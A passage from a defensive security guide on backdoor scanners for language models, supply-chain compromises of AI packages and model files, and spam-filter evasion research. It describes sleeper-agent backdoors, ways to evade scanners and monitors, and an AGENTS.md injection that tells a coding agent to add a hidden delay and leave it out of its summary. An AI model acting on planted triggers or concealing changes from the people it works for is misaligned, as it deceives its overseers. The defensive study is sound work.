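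The approach does not scale easily to language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the defender does not know which output to look for. A scanner developed at Microsoft narrows the search by using the model's own memory of the poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

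1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned training examples.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model gives the piece little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, its choice of next token becomes more certain, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
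4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models trained to give one fixed output and five of the six trained to write insecure code after the trigger. When it missed a model, either the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings or the scanner ranked it too low.

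The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. An alarm is at least easy to check, because the scanner supplies a candidate trigger that a person can try.

The researchers also ran two scanners from 2025 on the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output. ICLScan measures how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. To use ICLScan, the tester must know the planted behaviour.

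| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The winning scanner's developers ran this comparison. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its results may cover slightly different sets of models.

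### What the scanners miss

Microsoft's scanner looks mainly for fixed-string triggers in models backdoored by fine-tuning. Its search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The composite attack in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses such training so that the backdoor activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message.

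A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's assumption that models leak their poisoned training data, using a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free-running outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment did not run the full scanner, but the scanner has little to analyze if the poisoned data does not leak.

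In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour.

Fine-tuning a model can trigger a backdoor, according to work cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), so the mail provider should scan its assistant again after training it on customers' mail.

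Detection also depends on the planted behaviour. Microsoft's search for candidates can be done without knowing the behaviour, but its final step checks only for a fixed output or insecure code. Detecting an assistant that quietly copied attachments to a stranger would require another check.

A defender can instead monitor the model's activations while it runs. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that a simple classifier distinguished triggered from untriggered contexts with over 96% accuracy, but it had been trained on labelled examples of both. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier classifiers that performed very well without examples of the trigger, but warns that an attacker who knows about a classifier could train a backdoor to evade it. The signals may also be less distinct than designers of scanners assume. *Language Triggers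 Hijack Language Circuits* found that, in models that switch language after a trigger, many components that process the trigger also handle the output language in normal use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training on clean data may remove a backdoor even when nobody knows its trigger, though the results described earlier were mixed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of that work, adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

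*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training and improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports suppressing a language-switching backdoor by disabling selected internal features. Some features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not control the behaviour, so disabling the features that respond to a trigger is not enough.

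A model may still recognise a backdoor trigger even when the attack success rate has fallen. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses test agents that print a set phrase when they recognise the trigger and then carry out the harmful task, so researchers can measure recognition and action separately. If further training stops the action but the phrase still appears, part of the backdoor remains.

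### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. One of its constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone with a public key can check but only the owner of the matching secret key can feasibly produce.

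Suppose a dishonest contractor trains the provider's spam filter and adds a signature check. The check reads small details of a message, such as the choice between pairs of synonyms, as the bits of a signature. If the signature is valid, the filter sends the message to the inbox. Otherwise, it works normally. A tester who only sends messages and sees the verdicts would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Someone who inspects the filter's code might still notice the check.

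Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester with white-box access. It applies to a simple type of model whose training starts from randomly drawn numbers. The contractor draws these from a slightly altered distribution and then trains the model honestly. Telling the altered numbers from ordinary ones would require solving "continuous learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

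If the assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. The theorem does not rule out detecting some backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner found many. The proof also concerns a contractor who controls the training, unlike someone who posts poisoned web pages. The white-box result does not cover large language models. A defender who cannot detect a backdoor can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a customer's approval before the assistant runs a command.

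### Benchmark scores and scan reports

A good benchmark score is not evidence that a model is clean, because an attacker wants the model to score well. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists performance on clean data as one of the measures of a successful attack. In Hu and colleagues' tests of command writing, the largest poisoned agents scored higher than the clean agent, choosing the right first token 67.2% of the time compared with 64.6%.

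A scan report is more useful, provided it says what the scanner could have found. Fendley and colleagues separate fixed triggers, such as an inserted word, from those defined by a concept or style, and a report should do the same. For the mail provider's assistant, it might read like this:

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model examined | File hash and version; scanned after fine-tuning on customers' mail |
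| Triggers covered | Fixed strings of up to ten tokens; no topics or two-part triggers |
| Behaviours covered | Fixed outputs and insecure code; no misuse of attachments |
| Attempts | 510 outputs searched for leaked text; ten candidates tried on 24 prompts |
| Record on known models | 36 of 41 fixed-output and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors found; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Result | Highest candidate score and alarm threshold; any working trigger, with its success rate per attempt |

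If 1% of downloaded models had backdoors like the fixed-output ones in Microsoft's tests, a negative scan would lower the chance that a given model has such a backdoor to about 0.12%. A negative scan would not change the chance that the model has a backdoor the scanner cannot detect.

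## Checking the software and downloaded models a pipeline runs on

A backdoor scan examines a model's weights, the stored values of its parameters, so it misses attacks on the software that loads and runs the model. There is a lot of this software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving answers. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages they need to run. Those packages have dependencies of their own, bringing the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The mail provider would install fewer packages, because it only fine-tunes and serves one language model, but they would still contain far more code than its staff could read.

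### What a training or serving job trusts

| Component | What it does | How tampering takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Supply the code for training and serving | Malicious code runs with the job's permissions and can read mail, passwords and model files |
| Build systems | Test code and publish releases | An attacker publishes a malicious release under the project's real name |
| Model files | Store weights and sometimes code | Code runs when the file loads; altered weights change the answers |
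| Configuration and prompt templates | Set options and add standing text to each request | New instructions or altered formatting rules change what customers see |
| Random-number generators | Shuffle training data, set starting weights, help choose each token | Predictable numbers can bias training or output and expose private data |
| Drivers | Pass calculations to the graphics processors | A malicious driver runs with high privileges and could read or change what it passes on |

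Converting a model also carries a risk. To run a model with less computing power, developers often quantise it, which means rounding its weights, for example from 32 bits each to 8. Smith and Ingram cite attacks that are triggered by this rounding, so the model behaves well until someone quantises it. The provider should therefore scan the quantised version that customers will use.

### A public package with a private name

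Python developers install packages with a program called pip, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can register an unused name. Many organisations also keep packages on their own index and have pip search both. In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker registers the name of one of the organisation's packages on PyPI, and pip installs the attacker's package instead.

This happened to PyTorch, a major library for training neural networks, in December 2022. Its nightly builds, the test versions it publishes every day, needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. PyTorch explained that pip gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the wrong package. Stable releases were unaffected.

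The impostor package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables (where many jobs keep passwords), SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The program sent this data out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up a website's address. It ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the impostor had no data stolen.

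PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December, five days after the first affected installs, and published a warning the next day. It did not say who had found the package or how. It withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Victims cannot check these claims, so they still have to replace their keys.

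The mail provider can test for the same weakness by searching PyPI for the name of every package on its own index. It can register placeholders for unclaimed names, or set pip to use a single index that its staff control.

### Malicious releases of real packages

In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of genuine AI packages. One of these packages was LiteLLM, a library and gateway that lets one program call many companies' language models. On 24 March, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI with code that searched for passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

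LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline, as the suspected cause. The maintainers believe that attackers who had compromised Trivy stole publishing credentials and uploaded the two releases straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing only the source would not have revealed the attack. Version 1.82.8 also installed a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, and code in such a file can run even if no program imports LiteLLM.

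LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI (2026), which quarantined them, gives 2 hours 32 minutes and puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, and LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the latest version. At about 1,700 installs a minute over PyPI's 2 hours 32 minutes, that implies more than 100,000 downloads of the malicious releases, though automated builds probably account for many of them.

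Hundreds of bots also flooded the public GitHub discussion where victims were looking for advice, and the owner's account closed the discussion, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the group that first reported the attack to PyPI.

The following month, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises the code of a training run and so typically runs on the machines that hold the training data. The library's developer announced on 30 April that at least one release contained malicious code (advisory reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*, 2026). GitLab (2026) lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as affected and rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

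An attacker may not need stolen credentials if the build system is badly configured. Smith and Ingram describe how errors in the GitHub pipeline of TensorFlow, another major library, would have let an outsider take over build machines and create malicious releases.

### Model files that run code

Developers have long saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. A legitimate model file uses such calls to rebuild its tables of numbers, but an attacker can add one that starts their own program. Python makes that call while loading the file, before anyone uses the model, and the model may still work correctly afterward.

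In early 2024, researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, that ran malicious code when loaded. Hugging Face and others introduced protections, but Smith and Ingram note that researchers were still finding malicious pickle files there in early 2025. The protections evidently miss some files, though the share they miss can't be estimated from these finds.

Pickle files are hard to scan because they can call so many functions. A scanner that looks for a list of dangerous functions will miss a harmful call that is not on the list. It may also skip a damaged file as unreadable, even though Python runs the instructions in order until it reaches the damage.

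Keras, a library that many developers use with TensorFlow, lets them add small custom functions called Lambda layers to a model, and loading these can run code, as loading a pickle file can. Newer versions of Keras have a "safe mode" that blocks this. But Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still uses the old, vulnerable loading code for files from version 2.12 or earlier, so an attacker can get around safe mode by supplying a file in the old format.

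Safer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file should not run any code unless the loading software has a flaw. The numbers can still encode a backdoor. Some models also come with Python files that the user has to run to make the model work, and a safe weight format does not protect against malicious code in those files.

### A few altered neurons

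An attacker who can write to a stored model file can plant a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this with a technique called Lazarus, editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (the small units that make up a network). The altered neurons detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example, a change of date triggered an agent to download and run the attacker's code in the middle of a routine task. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses the same danger from poisoned datasets and checkpoints.

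Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. The attacker needs access to the model's storage, which a stolen staff account could provide, so the mail provider's own fine-tuned assistant is as exposed as a downloaded model.

The provider can look for such edits by comparing the model with the one it came from. For each neuron i, let wᵢ be its list of weights in the original and w′ᵢ the list in the copy under test. The relative change is

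cᵢ = ‖w′ᵢ − wᵢ‖ / ‖wᵢ‖

where the double bars mean the length of the list treated as a vector. Microsoft advises that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show large changes in a few vectors. If most neurons in the assistant changed by 1% or 2% and eight changed by 300%, the provider should find out why before using the model.

This comparison requires a trustworthy original. Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious weights, but says that reliable detection also requires the unmodified weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these audits. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that an audit would catch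 an attacker who designs edits to evade it. Such an attacker might, for example, spread the change over more neurons.

### Random numbers that an attacker can predict

Computers usually get random numbers from a generator that calculates a long sequence from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the same sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists the steps of machine-learning training that use random numbers and the harm an attacker could do at each.

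An attacker who controls how the training data is shuffled can choose which examples the model sees together and in what order. Earlier research used reordering to lower accuracy and even to plant backdoors. Checking the training data alone would not reveal this attack, because the examples themselves are unchanged. Bad starting weights can slow or stop training. Tampering can also falsify the results of robustness tests that add random noise to a model's inputs.

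Predictable random numbers can also compromise privacy. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one customer by adding random noise during training, but an attacker who can predict the noise may be able to subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues found machine-learning software that seeded its random-number generator from a fixed piece of text or the system clock. If the seed is the time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day training started has only 86,400 seeds to try.

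Statistical tests can catch a generator that produces the wrong distribution, such as too many large values, but not a good generator with a known seed, because its numbers have the right distribution. The provider has to check where the seed comes from and, for privacy noise, use a generator designed for cryptography. RNGGuard, a tool that Prabhu and colleagues built and tested on PyTorch, finds calls to random functions in a library's source code and replaces the insecure ones while the program runs. This slowed programs moderately, while an alternative version that tests the numbers continuously slowed them much more.

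Random numbers also affect a finished model's output. An image generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise, without changing the model's weights. When the user typed a prompt the attacker had anticipated, the generator produced the attacker's chosen image exactly, in 100 trials. With other prompts the effect was modest. Similarity to the chosen image was between 0.22 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated images.

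You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", by which they mean that checks of the weights and content filters cannot detect it. A tester could still detect it by comparing the installed packages with official copies, or by requesting the same picture several times and checking whether the results ever differ. Their defence feeds noise from a quantum device directly to the model. Much of the benefit probably comes from bypassing the tampered function, and noise from the operating system's secure generator would also bypass it. An attacker who can replace one function may also be able to replace the one that reads the quantum device.

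The mail provider's assistant uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. An attacker who tampered with those numbers could make the assistant favour some plausible wordings over others, but would still find it hard to force a token to which the model gives almost no probability.

### An unchanged model in an altered wrapper

Most downloaded models come with a wrapper (the code and text that build each prompt and format each answer) and configuration files that the wrapper reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a genuine model, alters these extra files and uploads the bundle again. Because the attacker leaves the weights unchanged, their hash still matches the official one.

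The altered wrapper changes the model's answers, for example by adding a line at the top, but only if a hidden marker in the wrapper matches values in the configuration file. A reviewer who reads only one of the two files is therefore less likely to notice the change. Arif and colleagues tried the design on fifteen deployments of language models, some of which also process images.

The wrapper also needs a secret key, which someone has to supply on the victim's machine while the system is running. An attacker who can arrange that could often do something simpler, and a wrapper that runs as ordinary code could change answers without any key. The mail provider should therefore hash the wrapper, templates and configuration files along with the weights, and compare them all with the developer's official release.

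Instruction files for coding agents have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious package for a project that OpenAI's Codex was working on. The package created a file of project instructions telling Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit this from its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of installing a malicious package, which can already run code. That is reasonable as far as the risk to the machine goes, but code the agent writes can remain in the product after someone removes the package.

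### Six checks and what gets past them

| Step | An attack it stops | An attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory | Continued use of LiteLLM 1.82.8 after the warning, even where another package installed it | A malicious release that nobody has reported |
| Pin versions and their hashes | The false torchtriton, whose hash would not match | A release that was already malicious when the provider recorded its hash |
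| Require signatures | A model file swapped by someone without the publisher's key | A backdoor from poisoned training data in a model that its real publisher signed |
| Load files in isolation | A pickle file that steals keys from the machine that opens it | A backdoor that waits for a trigger in a customer's mail |
| Restrict network access | LiteLLM's upload of stolen credentials | A wrapper that alters the assistant's replies |
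| Rebuild and compare | A package that differs from its public source code | Malicious code in the source itself |

The inventory has to include packages that other packages install, because some victims received LiteLLM that way. It should also record which parts belong together. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter (a small file of fine-tuning changes) only works properly with the base model it was trained on, yet no package manager checks this.

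**Pinned versions.** A pin makes pip install one named version instead of the latest, and a hash makes it reject any other file with that version number. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs, used pinned versions and was unaffected by the March attack. The provider eventually has to update its pins, but it can wait a set period before accepting a new release. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but the false torchtriton went unnoticed for up to five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the provider needs a way to let urgent ones through.

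**Signatures.** A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the attack. It recommends getting the public key from a fixed commit, a permanent snapshot of its source code, because an attacker who took over the project could otherwise replace the key with their own. A valid signature shows who published a model but doesn't show that its training was clean. Frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto also let a publisher sign a statement of how it built a file, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these frameworks cannot properly represent a model with several parent models and datasets from different organisations.

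**Isolated loading.** The provider should first open a downloaded model on a machine with no network connection, credentials or customer mail. If the model is a pickle file, staff can convert it to a format that stores only numbers, copy out the converted file and erase the machine. The backdoor scan and the weight comparison can then use the converted file.

**Network limits.** A serving machine needs to contact only a few known addresses, so the provider can block everything else. The block must cover DNS, because a firewall that stopped ordinary web traffic but let machines query any DNS server would not have stopped torchtriton from sending out stolen files. Microsoft also recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

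**Rebuilding.** After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching source code and found them clean. The provider can do the same for its most important packages. It can also repeat a format conversion and compare the hashes of the two outputs, because conversion usually gives the same output each time.

Training a large model twice on the same data does not produce identical files, so nobody can confirm how a developer trained a model by retraining it and comparing the results. A matching hash proves only that the provider has the file the developer published. The word-scoring spam filter is easier to check because its scores come from counting words. If the provider keeps the mail and labels from each weekly run, it can retrain the filter on a separate machine and should get exactly the same scores.

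## Testing a word-scoring spam filter against disguised messages

A spam filter with clean training data and untampered software can still misjudge a disguised message. The spammer wants to change as little as possible, because every change may make the message less persuasive. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, write his problem as

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ for which g(x′) = legitimate

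Here x is the message the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the version he does send, g is the filter's classification and c is the cost of the changes. The simplest cost is the number of words added or removed. This assigns a high cost to swapping a word for its synonym, so Ke and colleagues also use a cost that doesn't penalise such swaps. Neither cost measures whether the message still works. Deleting the web address from an advertisement changes only one word but makes it useless, so a tester has to add the condition that x′ still serves its purpose.

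### Why added words work

Many spam filters add up a weight for each word. In a naive Bayes filter, a common type, the score is

score(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = ln [ P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate) ]

where xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and b depends on how much of all mail is spam. The filter blocks a message whose score is above the threshold.

Suppose an advertisement scores 4.0, the threshold is 1.0 and the spammer knows some innocent words worth −0.4 each. Adding eight of them brings the score to 0.8, just below the threshold. A word needs to be only about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam to have this weight. If the spammer also misspells a word worth 1.5 so that the filter no longer recognises it, four innocent words are enough.

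The filter is vulnerable because each word has the same weight in every message. An innocent word lowers the spam score of an advertisement for watches as much as it lowers the score of a letter from a colleague, so a list of such words that works for one spam campaign will work for the next. SpamBayes combines its word scores differently but has the same weakness.

### Finding the good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer needs to get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (maxent) filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maxent sets the weights jointly to fit the labels as well as possible. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labelling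 mistakes.

In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get the typical blocked message through. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the best choice of public text, 112 were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. But the best text for one filter was the worst for the other, and without feedback a spammer couldn't know that he had chosen badly. With Reuters news articles, he would have needed 735 words to get past the maxent filter.

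In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter. He starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, and changes words in the first until the filter blocks it. This leaves him with two messages that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. He then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the barely blocked message, and counts a word as "good" if it gets the message through. A longer version of the search also compares the good words with each other and keeps the strongest.

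| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maxent | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Took the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searched for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. The maxent filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but the active attacks needed far fewer words against it because it gave some words very large weights. Its most innocent word alone supplied 63% of the score reduction that the typical blocked message needed. A provider choosing between the two filters by accuracy on ordinary mail would have picked the one that is easier to evade.

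For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) took one very short advertisement for anti-spyware software and made 1,000 versions of it for each number of added words. With 100 common words added, SpamBayes classified 943 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. It classified none as legitimate with 100 random dictionary words, but 858 with 400. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version.

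A message of a dozen words contains little evidence of spam, which may be why 100 common words were enough to outweigh it here but not in the Hotmail tests, though the training mail also differed. A test of one advertisement can't give a general success rate, but the different results for SpamBayes and CRM114 show that a word list tested on one filter may fail completely on another.

### How many test messages reveal a cheap disguise

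The search for good words produces a list that an attacker can use in many messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to get a single message past the filter with little more change than necessary. They call a type of filter learnable if the number of queries grows only polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of features, such as words.

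For filters that add up weights, they proved that it does. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes. If each feature is the presence or absence of a word and every change costs the same, he can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from a legitimate message, whose differences from his spam count as the changes. He then repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two with one, keeping each step if the resulting message still passes the filter. When no such step is left, the disguise is within the factor of two.

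Results on the Hotmail filters were better than the guarantee. More than half the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more. With a list of 1,000 common words to choose from, the median disguise changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, compared with 12 words and 10,000 queries against maxent. These figures exclude runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the threshold. That happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maxent.

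Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to filters for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker can search for the smallest change that disguises a message without working out where the boundary runs. He keeps a lower and an upper limit on the size of that change and narrows the gap by testing sizes in between, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants.

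Both theories assume that the filter stays fixed and that the attacker knows which features it uses and can construct any combination of them. Real spammers can't always construct the combination they want, because they don't control everything in a message's headers. The results therefore apply to a capable attacker facing a filter between two retraining runs.

### A filter that expects disguises

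*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game in which the spammer moves after seeing the filter and the filter's owner then responds. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one point for each word added to disguise it, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The owner lost one point for each spam message missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message blocked.

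The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. The owner's improved filter works backwards from this. When a message x′ arrives, it estimates the probability that a spammer would have produced it:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, they found:

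| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the improved filter | Legitimate mail blocked (ordinary / improved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested | 2 / not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

The improved filter made up almost all of the loss caused by added words, but the spammer in this test matched the filter's assumptions exactly. Both sides knew each other's costs, and the spammer never added more words than he needed. In the earlier example, the advertisement with eight innocent words scores 0.8. Removing one word would push the score back above 1.0, so the improved filter treats the message as a possible disguise. With nine words it scores 0.4, and removing one raises the score only to 0.8, still below the threshold, so by the paper's formulas the filter would no longer treat it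 as a possible disguise. One unnecessary word could therefore defeat the method, so the result in the table is a best case.

### How people rewrite a blocked message

Ke and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter that scored 500 words against real people, rather than the efficient searcher that formal models assume. They recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to get spam and phishing messages past the filter. Each person did at most two tasks, with up to 20 submissions per task. After each submission, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, how close it was to the original. They earned $1 to $5 per task, with higher pay for a delivered message that stayed close to the original.

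The filter blocked 77% of submissions and let 23% through. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, but people built on their earlier versions, so their attempts weren't independent and the true chance may have been different.

Participants added more words than they removed, and the additions often amounted to over 40% of the previous version. Changes of one or two characters made up more than 45% of edits, and many of these were deliberate misspellings. Synonyms made up less than 3%, so a test that only substitutes synonyms would miss most of these edits. But the participants weren't professional spammers, and their pay depended on word counts rather than on whether anyone would still respond to the message.

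In another version of the task, the filter reversed 10% of its verdicts at random. It then blocked 82% of submissions, and participants' average scores fell from 26.9 to 20.3 on a scale from 10 to 100. If the 82% counts verdicts after the reversals, the filter would have caught about 90% without them, and roughly half of the messages that got through did so only because of a reversal. Most reversals would have delivered a message that should have been blocked, and the participant would then have built on a disguise that didn't work. This may explain why the odds of being blocked were more than 20 times higher right after a reversed verdict.

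### Running the test

The mail provider can combine these methods into a test of a frozen copy of its own filter.

1. **Choose the messages.** Take recent spam that the filter currently catches, from many different campaigns. With 400 messages, the margin of error on the success rate is about five percentage points. Record how far each score is above the threshold, because messages that barely fail are easy to disguise.
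2. **Fix the allowed edits.** Set a maximum number of added words, misspellings and substitutions, and forbid changes to the link or telephone number that the spammer needs. The list should suit the filter. SpamBayes counts a word once per message, but POPFile counts every repetition, a feature that Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) exploited to get spam delivered.
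3. **Fix the knowledge and the query budget.** Run the test with no queries, with 20 and with several thousand, and reveal only the folder unless a real sender could see the score. Count the queries used to build a word list as well as those used on each message. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages a reasonable price for a campaign of 10 million, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.
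4. **Check that the meaning survives.** Show each disguised message to people who don't know the verdict, and ask what it offers and how they would respond. If they can't tell, count the attempt as a failure.
5. **Report success against cost.** Give the share of messages delivered at each number of edits and queries, along with the false positive rate. The Hotmail result in this form is that half the spam passed naive Bayes with 29 added words and about 62,000 queries, at a false positive rate of 10%.

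The people in step 4 need to see the message as a mail program displays it. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers use formatting to include text that a filter reads but the recipient never sees. A spammer can hide a hundred innocent words this way without making the advertisement less persuasive. Betts and colleagues find such messages by comparing the text in a message's source with the words that character-recognition software reads from the displayed page. The provider can make the same comparison and report hidden words separately from visible ones.

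### What the defences cost in lost mail

The simplest defence is to lower the threshold. In the example, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 forces the spammer to add ten innocent words instead of eight, but the filter then blocks every legitimate message that scores between 0.2 and 1.0. Lowd and Meek found the same trade-off in the Hotmail filters, which were easier to evade at a false positive rate of 5% than at 10%.

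**Frequent retraining** was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised spam by adding up to 100 words from the lists their active attacks had found. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and more than 99% for maxent. They then added 5,000 newly labelled messages, including disguised spam, to the training data and gave them extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. But the simulated spammer kept using his old lists, so the provider should also repeat the search for good words on the retrained filter.

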